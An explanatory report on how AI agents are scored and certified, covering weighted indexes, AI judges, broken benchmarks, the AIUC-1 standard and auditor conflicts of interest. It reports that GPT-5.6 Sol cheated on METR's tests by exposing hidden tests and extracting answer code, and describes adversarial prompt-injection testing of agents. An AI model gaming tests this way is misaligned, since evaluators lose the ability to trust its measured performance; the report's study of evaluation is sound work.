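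A weighted average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In AgentPulse, an index from Gao and colleagues, the coding agent Cline rose from seventh to second among 11 agents, replacing Codex in second place. Cline solved only 38.0% of the tasks on the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, while Codex solved 69.1%. After weighting, Codex led by 0.081 points on benchmarks, but Cline led by 0.138 on adoption, where Codex scored zero. The benchmark and the combined score ranked 22 of the 55 possible pairs of agents differently.

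The software review site G2 awards points for finished tasks. Every customer service agent gets the same 50 tasks in a simulated company, each worth up to 5 points, for a maximum of 250. A failed or missing task earns nothing. All current tasks are worth the same, so the total is equivalent to a success rate, but G2 plans to add harder tasks worth 10 and 20 points. AI judges also score accuracy, policy compliance and relevance, which G2 reports separately. G2's *Agent Evaluations* describes a fourth criterion, completeness, which a program checks by looking at what happened in the simulated company's systems.

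G2 plans to repeat its test runs but has not yet done so. If an agent passes 80% of 50 tasks run once each, that pass rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Agents with 200 and 215 points may well be equally good, but G2 still ranks them by their unrounded scores.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes and sets minimum requirements that a high average score can't offset. AI judges rate the agent from 0 to 3 on each of 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has a time or spending limit. A rating *r* earns a credit of (*r*/3) × *e*, where *e* depends on the evidence and runs from 0.50 for documentation to 1.00 for an assessor's own test. A weighted average of these credits gives a score out of 100, and every 12.5 points earns a stripe.

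Gates then cap the number of stripes. An agent gets at most one stripe if it rates below 2 on any applicable safety requirement, and at most two if its safety behaviours haven't been demonstrated in actual runs. In the worked example from Naik and colleagues, a score of 51.25 would earn four stripes, but the agent gets two because the evidence comes only from its code and documents.

The demonstrations are fairly demanding. For instructions hidden in outside text, the agent has to face at least 20 attacks, five times each, without once taking a harmful action. If those 100 runs are independent, they support a failure rate below about 3%. If each attack always has the same outcome, the runs amount to only 20 results and support a failure rate below 13.9%.

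Two invented refund agents show how the choice of rule changes the winner:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks passed, out of 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Complex tasks passed, out of 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Attacks resisted, out of 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Customer rating, out of 100 | 90 | 80 |
| **Pass threshold** (95% of tasks) | 96%, approved | 92%, human review |
| **Weighted average** (tasks 60%, attacks 20%, customers 20%) | 92.6 | 91.2 |
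| **Task points** (5 for simple, 20 for complex) | 720 | 760 |
| **Minimum requirement** (resist every attack) | Fails | Passes |

Agent A wins on the threshold and the average, and Agent B on the other two. A shop that lets an agent pay out money should probably start with the minimum requirement, since three attacks in twenty got past Agent A. It can then use an average to choose among the agents that are left. (Sites that collect votes between pairs of agents use yet another method, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into a strength score.)

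Exact weights may matter less than they seem to. When Gao and colleagues moved each weight by 10 percentage points, no agent moved more than one place. Naik and colleagues graded 30 agent projects, then randomly varied their weights, evidence credits and similar settings 2,000 times. Each run changed the final stripes of at most one project, whereas lowering the minimum safety rating from 2 to 1 changed the stripes of 13. Buyers should therefore look most closely at what a rater includes and where it sets its minimums. In AgentStripes, those minimums rest on the developers' judgement, and nobody has yet checked them against real harm.

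Someone also has to choose which scores earn which label. ServiceNow's *Agentic evaluation run results*, a guide for companies that build agents on its platform, calls a task completion rate of 50–69% "Moderate". Anything lower is "Poor" and comes with advice not to deploy. Customers can change these thresholds, so two companies could give the same results different labels.

Bousetouane would separate the score from the decision to release an agent. Under his specification, a low score leads to human review, and only a proven failure or a prohibited use blocks the agent. A failure is proven only if a program or an identified person confirms it from evidence of what the agent did. A log showing that the refund agent paid $1,000 to the wrong account could therefore block it, whatever its average score. If an AI judge suspects that the agent invented an excuse, a person has to review the case.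 This takes staff time, but the results from AgentStripes suggest that it is worthwhile.

### How far AI judges agree

Naik and colleagues had three AI judges grade each project and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the judges and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Alpha was 0.854 over all capabilities, so the judges disagreed about 15% as much as they would have by chance. On the six safety requirements it was 0.758.

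Both figures are above 0.667, the lowest value that Krippendorff accepts for tentative conclusions, but 10 of the 40 capabilities were below it. Alpha was 0.37 for whether the agent keeps outside text apart from its instructions, and 0.22 for whether it reports or handles errors. A low alpha can be misleading when nearly all the ratings are the same. Alpha was only 0.50 for whether other people can run the agent, even though 74 of the 80 ratings were 2.

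The final levels were less dependable than these figures suggest. When a new panel of judges saw the same evidence, 27 of 30 projects kept their level. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.79. When the evidence had also changed for most projects, only 11 of 22 levels matched. About 45% would have matched by chance, so kappa was 0.09.

The reason was that the judges saw only a selection of each project's files. They could read at most 90,000 characters, or 8 to 26 files, while the largest project had 1,398 files. They were told to abstain if a capability might have been in a file they hadn't seen. An abstention could leave a gate undecided and change the level, but alpha excludes abstentions. Alpha was still 0.812 in the comparison where half the levels changed. A rater that reports how well its AI judges agree should also report how it chose what to show them.

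Agreement among these judges is weak evidence that they were right. All of them came from one family of models, so they could easily share a mistake, and no human graded the projects for comparison.

### What counts as a success?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reports a model's ability at software work as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. In June 2026, METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often, at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In some runs, Sol added code to its interim submissions to reveal hidden tests. In one task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

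METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol's rank also depends on the rule. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. Sol ranks behind it if cheating counts as failure and far ahead if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few runs can change a long estimate a lot.

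Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits a buyer who wants the work done within the rules, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to pass by any means, including ones a shop would not want a refund agent to use. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

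If a refund agent solves 60 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 20, its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if those tasks are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. A rater could publish all three scores along with the rate of cheating. METR did much the same, and it relied on other evidence, including scores OpenAI had shared, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

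### When the tasks are wrong

Even without cheating, faulty tasks can make a score misleading. In SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real software projects, a model must write code that passes hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the whole set. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the set. Neither review covered the tasks the filter let through, so both could have missed some broken tasks.

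The faults can push a score either way. Some hidden tests require details missing from the instructions, so correct code fails. Other tests check too little, so unfinished code passes. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, which it could have done through weak tests, good guesses or answers it had already seen. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

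OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge of it. However, a separate audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI also had to reverse its own advice. In February, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Codex beat Cline. OpenAI had found faults in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, but it chose tasks that models often failed, so the share in the full benchmark is probably lower.

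A few faulty tasks can decide whether an agent gets a certificate. If 6 tasks in 100 are impossible, an agent that completes all the others scores 94 and fails if the pass mark is 95. Before setting the pass mark, a certifier should read a sample of the failed runs and have people attempt the tasks.

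## How is an agent certified today, and how long does the certificate hold?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. Certified companies include Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. Certification usually takes four to ten weeks.

### The steps to an AIUC-1 certificate

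The maker first chooses what to certify. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the maker decides which product counts as one and which tools, data flows and settings the assessment covers. The maker of the refund agent could submit a version that only refunds the customer's original card and leave out one that also sends bank transfers, even if it sells both under the same name.

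*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the next steps. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. AIUC's staff compare the maker's policies and safeguards with the standard and help the maker fill the gaps. AIUC then tests the agent by trying to make it invent facts, leak data, obey hidden instructions or misuse its tools. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

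That evidence includes policy documents, and Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor also has to review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. BSI offers these audits too, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes them as covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

After each annual audit, the auditor writes the report, and AIUC reviews it and issues the certificate. AIUC also wrote the standard and sells insurance for certified agents, so it has several interests in the outcome. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months.

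AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the standard's release of 15 July 2026. That release has 51 requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Requirements for quarterly outside tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
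| Security | 10 | 1 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authorized scope |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | Name a person who approves changes to the agent |
| Society | 2 | 0 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures a company "should" take and others it "may" take. Some whole requirements are optional, including flagging risky outputs to a human reviewer and letting users stop the agent.

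AIUC's submission uses an unauthorized refund as its example. To show that the agent can't make one, the maker would supply the agent's transaction limits, its records of tool calls and the settings that restrict it to approved tools. A tester would then try to get the agent to take forbidden actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary measure, so a certified agent may be able to pay refunds up to its limit without that approval.

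The requirements and their lists of measures contain no numerical pass mark. For example, they call for a test for invented facts at least every three months but set no limit on how often an agent may invent them. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of that requirement from an earlier release, lists the typical evidence as an outside tester's report with findings and a schedule for fixes. A maker can therefore have failures, fix them and still get the certificate. That seems reasonable, since a rule against any failure would reward easy tests, but it also means that two certified agents can have quite different failure rates. The maker also defines how serious each kind of failure is, on a scale that suits its own tolerance for risk.

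Judging by the wording of the standard, documents alone can satisfy many requirements. Most of the accountability domain consists of plans, policies and records, such as a plan for handling security breaches. In the data domain, the only "should" measure for protecting trade secrets is guidance on what not to type in, while software that detects secrets in the agent's answers is a "may" measure.

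Zeltser warns buyers to look closely at the safety and society domains for the same reason. In the society domain, the only "should" measure under each requirement is test results from the developer of the underlying model. The maker of the refund agent could submit that developer's results on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction without testing anything itself. The safety domain is more mixed, since a written list of risks and their severity meets one requirement but three others call for outside tests.

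### What KPMG published about aIQ Capture

In August 2026, KPMG's US firm became the first of the Big Four accounting firms to certify an agent under AIUC-1. The agent, aIQ Capture, interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns what they know into material for client work, according to CFO Dive. KPMG (2026) announced that the agent had undergone more than 900 technical tests covering invented facts, conversations in high-risk fields, content safety, hidden instructions and other scenarios. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

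A client would need to know much more to interpret that number. KPMG's announcement omits the agent's version, the model behind it, its tools, the dates of the tests and the name of the auditor. It also omits how many tests addressed each risk, what counted as a pass and how many tests the agent failed. An agent with no critical or major vulnerabilities may still have many lesser ones, and KPMG didn't publish the severity scale. If the 900 tests had been independent and the agent had passed them all, the results would have supported a failure rate below about 0.33%, but KPMG didn't claim that the agent passed every test.

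KPMG's number of tests is also hard to compare with the numbers for other certificates. Sensiba says every agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC certifies it. Each of KPMG's tests may have consisted of several prompts, or some agents may get more testing than others.

A client can infer that AIUC tested some version of aIQ Capture and that this version met the requirements that applied to it. The client can't infer how often the agent fails, whether it is safer than an uncertified rival, or anything about KPMG's other agents. For an agent that interviews consultants, the worst likely failure is carrying one client's confidential information into work for another. Sigman lists data leaks among the risks that AIUC tests for, but KPMG didn't mention them in its announcement, so a client with sensitive business should ask about them.

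KPMG's Tahirkheli said that the certificate doesn't eliminate risk and that not every agent needs one. KPMG may be willing to show clients more in private, since certified companies receive a full audit report with the test results. Fin, which is itself certified, advises buyers to ask for that report and not rely on the badge.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the STAR Registry and NIST

KPMG already had a certificate, obtained in November 2025, under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to run its AI work. An auditor might check that the refund agent's maker has assessed the risk of wrong payments, put someone in charge of reducing it and reviewed the results. None of these checks requires running the agent, so a maker could follow its procedures and still sell an agent that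 pays refunds on forged receipts.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | How an organization manages its AI | A defined agent and the controls around it |
| Tests of the agent's behavior | Not part of the certificate | At least every three months |
| How long it lasts | Three years | 12 months |
| Repeat audits | Every year, in shorter form | Every year |
| Who accredits the auditors | Outside accreditation bodies | AIUC |

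The yearly checks under ISO/IEC 42001 take about a third as long as the first audit, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. They consist of reviewing documents and meeting the people responsible. The certificate's three-year term is more defensible than it would be for a certificate about an agent's behavior, where three years would be far too long, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its software.

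The two schemes also differ in who checks the auditors. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes an international standard on the competence and consistency of bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Three outside bodies have accredited BSI, for example, to do this work. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a maker holds both certificates. A large company making a major purchase could reasonably insist on both, but a small shop would probably learn more from the tests of the agent.

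Buyers can look up both kinds of certificate in the STAR Registry, a public list in which cloud and AI providers document their security and privacy controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that helped develop AIUC-1, runs the registry. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 the Alliance announced that listed companies with an AIUC-1 certificate could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The announcement doesn't describe any further test for the mark, so the mark makes the certificate easier to find but adds no new evidence about the agent. The mark appears on a company's entry, but the certificate usually covers one product, so a buyer still has to find out which product that is.

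The US government's work on agent standards is at an earlier stage. In early 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* points to a request for information on agent security, with replies due by 9 March, and a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization, with comments due by 2 April. NIST planned listening sessions from April and promised guidelines later, but the launch set no requirements that an auditor could use to pass or fail an agent.

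AIUC suggests using NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems for AIUC-1's attack tests. The July 2026 release of the standard still cites the classification's 2023 edition, although NIST published a new one in March 2025.

### How a certificate goes out of date

A certificate describes an agent as it was during the assessment. Changing its model afterward may make the agent better at handling refunds but easier to trick, and the agent's maker doesn't always control when this happens, because the model's supplier may update it. A new line in the agent's instructions, such as "be generous with loyal customers", may lead it to pay claims it used to refuse. Adding a tool for sending bank transfers gives thieves a new way to receive money. Raising the agent's payout limit from $100 to $1,000 may leave the error rate unchanged but make some errors ten times as expensive.

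The certificate can become outdated even if nobody changes the agent. The shop may start selling in another country, where customers write in a language the testers never used, or thieves may discover a new trick.

In its submission, AIUC recommends that financial firms reassess a system after any of these changes. AIUC-1 itself requires a company to decide which changes need formal approval, and its list is shorter: a new model, a material change to the main instructions, the addition or removal of safeguards, and a change in how people use the agent. New tools and higher payout limits aren't on the list, but any other change with a material effect also counts. AIUC's example is a 10% change in test performance.

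A 10% threshold is far too loose for refunds. If the agent's success rate falls from 96% to 87%, the drop is less than 10%, whether the company measures it in percentage points or as a share of the original rate. Yet the agent's errors have more than tripled, from 4% to 13% of requests. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a month would have 1,300 errors instead of 400. A maker can choose a stricter threshold, and a buyer should ask which one the maker chose.

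When a change does need approval, the company must, under the requirements, run internal tests and have a named person there sign off, but it doesn't have to move up the next outside test. If outside tests take place every three months and changes happen at random times between them, a change waits a month and a half on average for the next one. The refund agent would handle about 15,000 requests in that time. A maker that updates its agent every two weeks releases about 26 versions a year, and most of them will never go through an outside test.

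### Ways to keep a certificate current

A fixed expiry date is the simplest safeguard. Buyers understand it, and the maker can't avoid a new assessment by insisting that nothing important has changed. Cloud Security Alliance guidelines for auditing AI applications also allow at most 12 months between independent audits. But an expiry date doesn't depend on changes to the agent, so a maker could replace the model a week after getting the certificate and display the badge for another 51 weeks.

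The certifier can also require a new test after certain changes. AIUC recommends that firms work out which risks, safeguards and tests each change affects. It generally prefers a targeted retest to a full one if the firm can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the system. Showing this is difficult with a language model, because one new sentence in its instructions could affect any of its answers. The firm should therefore also rerun at least a sample of the old tests. The certifier also has to learn of the change, and it normally relies on the firm to report it.

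Continuous monitoring can catch problems that nobody reports. The maker or the shop could track refund sizes, the number of refunds staff later reverse and the number of complaints, and investigate any sudden change. For monitoring, AIUC recommends relying on records of what the agent did, such as its payments and the permissions it used, because a model's explanation of its reasoning may not match the steps it took.

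Monitoring only catches errors that leave a trace, though. Customers may complain when the agent wrongly refuses them, but a thief won't report a payment the agent made by mistake. In AIUC-1, ongoing monitoring of the agent's outputs across its risk categories is optional. Activity logs are a core requirement, but protecting them from later alteration is optional.

A certifier can respond to what it learns by suspending or withdrawing a certificate. It should suspend the certificate after a missed test or a major change that nobody has assessed yet, and withdraw it if the maker hides changes or can't fix a serious fault. AIUC suggests that an assessment record state whether the system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment, but AIUC-1's requirements don't specify which test result would make a maker lose its certificate.

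Buyers also need a way to check whether a certificate is still valid, because a maker can leave an old badge on its website. A public register could show the current status. The STAR Registry might serve this purpose, but the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement covers only how companies add the AIUC-1 mark, not how the Alliance removes it when a certificate lapses.

### A worked change

Suppose the refund agent passes its tests on 1 June. It can refund up to $100 to the card the customer used. The testers made 300 attempts to get money they weren't owed, and none worked, which suggests that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. On 10 June, the maker wants to raise the limit to $1,000 and add bank transfers for customers whose cards have expired. The next outside test is due on 1 September, 83 days later.

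If 200 people a month try to cheat the shop and 1% succeed, the shop loses at most $200 a month under the old limit and $2,000 under the new one. The real loss could be much higher. An agent that will send $1,000 to any bank account is likely to attract more thieves, and the 1% figure doesn't cover bank transfers because the testers never tried one.

The certifier should keep the certificate in force for the old configuration and treat the new one as uncertified until it passes a targeted retest. Similarly, AIUC's general advice is that when a change takes an agent outside its approved limits, the firm should revisit its decision before expanding the agent's use.

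The retest should include attacks that use bank transfers and claims between $100 and $1,000. The tester can keep most of the earlier results on rude or invented answers, because the model is the same, but should rerun some of those tests because the model will now read a description of the new tool.

If none of 300 new attacks succeeds, the certifier can extend the certificate to the new configuration. If any succeeds, the result no longer supports an attack success rate below 1%, and the maker should fix the cause and have the agent tested against a new set of attacks. A shop that can't wait for the retest could have a person approve every bank transfer and every refund above $100.

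### What a buyer should look for

A buyer should be able to find six details on the certificate or in the report behind it. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| Detail | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | "Our AI platform" | Refund agent for standard retail orders |
| Version | "Latest version" | Release 4.2, with the versions of the model and instructions |
| Tools and permissions | "Secure integrations" | Looks up orders; refunds up to $100 to the original card |
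| Data flows | "Full privacy protection" | Reads orders and receipts; sends text to the model's supplier, which doesn't keep it |
| Test date | "Certified in 2026" | Tested on 1 June 2026; next test due by 1 September |
| Failures found | "Passed hundreds of tests" | 6 wrong payments in 300 attacks; cause fixed; none in 300 new attacks |

UMass Chan Medical School says its assessment reports include the system's version, configuration and workflow, the evaluation dates, failure patterns, and the limits of the assessment. The applicant may check a draft for factual errors but can't change the evaluation criteria.

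A buyer should also ask which release of AIUC-1 the auditor used, because AIUC updates the standard every quarter. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The buyer then has to compare the report with its own installation. AIUC says a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has configured the system properly. If the certificate covers refunds up to $100 but the buyer has set its limit at $1,000, the buyer should lower the limit or test the larger refunds itself.

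## Does it matter who pays the certifier?

A certificate's value depends on the honesty of the people who issue it. Under AIUC-1 and many other schemes, the agent's maker chooses and pays the auditor. Evidence from other industries suggests that this makes auditors too lenient, and one randomised trial found that a different arrangement made them much more honest.

### How leniency wins clients

Suppose the maker of the refund agent pays its auditor $20,000 a year, of which $5,000 is profit. The auditor discovers that the agent often skips the identity check. If the auditor refuses to pass the agent, the maker may go to a competitor, and the auditor loses perhaps five years of profit, or $25,000. If the auditor passes it, there may be a 2% chance of a scandal that costs the auditor $500,000, for an expected cost of $10,000. Passing the agent is therefore better for the auditor's business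 as long as the chance of a scandal is below 5%.

An auditor can favor the maker without lying, by looking at a smaller sample of logs or accepting the maker's promise to fix a problem later. Competition adds to the pressure to be lenient, because makers will prefer auditors known for easy audits, and an auditor that has already decided to pass its clients can charge less by checking less.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that AIUC-1 could have this problem because SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's general controls, already does. He thinks auditors' promises of a "fast and easy" process have threatened SOC 2's credibility. When Schellman (2026) became the first authorized AIUC-1 auditor, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the partnership would make certification "faster and more efficient", which may only mean less duplicated work.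 But Schellman also said it would provide "certification guidance" as well as collect evidence independently, and an auditor who has told a maker how to pass may be reluctant to conclude that the advice didn't work.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell mortgage-backed bonds paid a credit rating agency to grade them. If one agency was too strict, the bank could try another. Zeltser says this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings and considers it the closest precedent for AIUC-1.

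*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different rating methods could produce a gap, but they wouldn't easily explain why it widened with the business at stake.

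Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that produced them, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. So the agency seems to have had the expertise to rate more accurately.

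In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. An agency that is paid before it gives a rating has less to lose from a low one, but it may still want the issuer's next deal.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to change how factories were audited. Since 1996, the most polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Existing safeguards required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

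Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in two regions over two years, and about half of them were randomly assigned to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
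- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

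To find out how honest the old system was, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants that had stayed in it. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously: 73% of them fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' numbers. (A certifier could look for the same pattern in agents' test scores, though a cluster just above the pass mark could also mean that makers stop improving their agents once they pass.)

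Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, and the reduction in pollution was clear for water but not for air. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the ones the regulator punished most severely.

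The trial's main lesson for certifying agents is that rules and threats of disqualification did little while the plants chose and paid their auditors. The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on one another. For instance, an auditor with a higher fee but no risk of a repeat check could keep the fee and still accept a bribe.

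There are two other reasons for caution. The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas a maker that fails a voluntary certification can usually keep selling its agent. And the money for the central pool was raised for the study, so the trial didn't test whether companies would pay into one.

### AIUC's four roles

AIUC has more at stake in a certificate than an ordinary auditor does, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. When the company launched with $15 million in funding, Fortune (2025) already described its goal as building the insurance, audit and certification infrastructure for AI agents.

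According to Zeltser, the security commentator Zack Korman argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. A stricter standard would mean fewer certified agents and fewer insurance customers. A harder test could drive away a maker that is already paying for certification. An auditor that often disagreed with AIUC would risk its accreditation. None of this is evidence that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed.

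Some of AIUC's customers also have other roles in certification. After getting its own agent certified, KPMG announced that it would join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help shape AIUC's standards, and Dattani said the certification could lead to "a broader assurance relationship". Fieldguide (2026), which Schellman audited for AIUC-1, sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, so the firms that assess agents are also its potential customers. Buyers should know about these ties, although a small industry will always have some overlap and a standard written without the companies that use it could be impractical.

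AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create false confidence in many places at once, which is a good reason not to rely on AIUC alone.

### When the insurance argument works

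Zeltser reports that the founders answer this criticism by saying AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies, so careless certification would cost it money. Rating agencies before 2008 had no such exposure to the bonds they graded. The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on the insurance contract.

Suppose the refund agent is unsound and will cause $300,000 of harm a year on average:

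| Part of the harm | Expected yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Covered by the insurance | $120,000 |
| Above the policy's cap | $30,000 |
| Excluded, such as losses from a tool added after the tests | $50,000 |
| Falls on customers who never make a claim | $100,000 |

Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 for certifying the agent and the insurance premium is $60,000. If AIUC carries the whole risk, it takes in $90,000 and pays out $120,000. It loses $30,000 by certifying the agent, so in this case the founders are right.

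Suppose AIUC carries only 10% of the risk and passes the rest to other insurers, who pay it a 15% commission on their part of the premium. AIUC earns $30,000 from the certificate, $6,000 in premiums and $8,100 in commission. Its share of the claims is $12,000, which leaves a profit of $32,100 from certifying a bad agent. With these numbers, AIUC would lose money on certifying the agent only if it kept more than about 57% of the risk.

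How the losses are split matters because other insurers seem to be involved. When the voice company ElevenLabs took out the first policy backed by AIUC-1, AIUC credited the certification tests with enabling "leading insurers" to offer the cover (*ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance*, 2026). A buyer who finds the founders' reply persuasive should ask what share of the losses AIUC keeps.

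Outside insurers could also make the certificate more trustworthy. If they carry most of the risk, they have good reason to demand the full test results and to stop offering cover if certified agents keep causing losses. They probably have more influence over AIUC than any single shop. It will take a few years of claims to show whether they use that influence.

Even an insurer that carries all the risk has little reason to prevent harm it won't pay for. Suppose a different agent causes $60,000 a year in insured losses and wrongly refuses $100,000 in refunds to customers who give up without complaining. With the same fees and premium, AIUC would make $30,000 from certifying it. Policies that cover customers' claims help, but only when customers know they have been wronged and think a claim is worth the trouble.

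The insurer can also charge more. If the premium for the first agent were $100,000 instead of $60,000, AIUC could carry the whole risk, certify the agent and still make $10,000. Insurance gives a company a strong reason to estimate risk accurately, but not necessarily to refuse certificates. The shop sees the same badge whether the agent's risk is low or high, so it might learn more from the premium than from the certificate. And if the maker of a certified agent buys no insurance, AIUC has no claims to pay on that agent.

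Finally, many agents could fail together. If 100 certified agents used the same model and one fault in that model caused $300,000 of insured losses per agent, the total would be $30 million, twice what AIUC raised at its launch. A young company's owners can lose no more than they have invested, so the threat of a very large loss may not make them much more careful.

### What the AICPA partnership changes

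One remedy for AIUC's conflicts would be supervision by an established outside body. In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. According to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, the partners describe the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

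The SOC 2 part does come with outside authority, because the AICPA governs SOC 2 and consults the public on its rules. A draft revision of the SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026). The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board also voted in February to seek comments on the broader standards for this kind of work, with at least 120 days for replies (AICPA, 2026).

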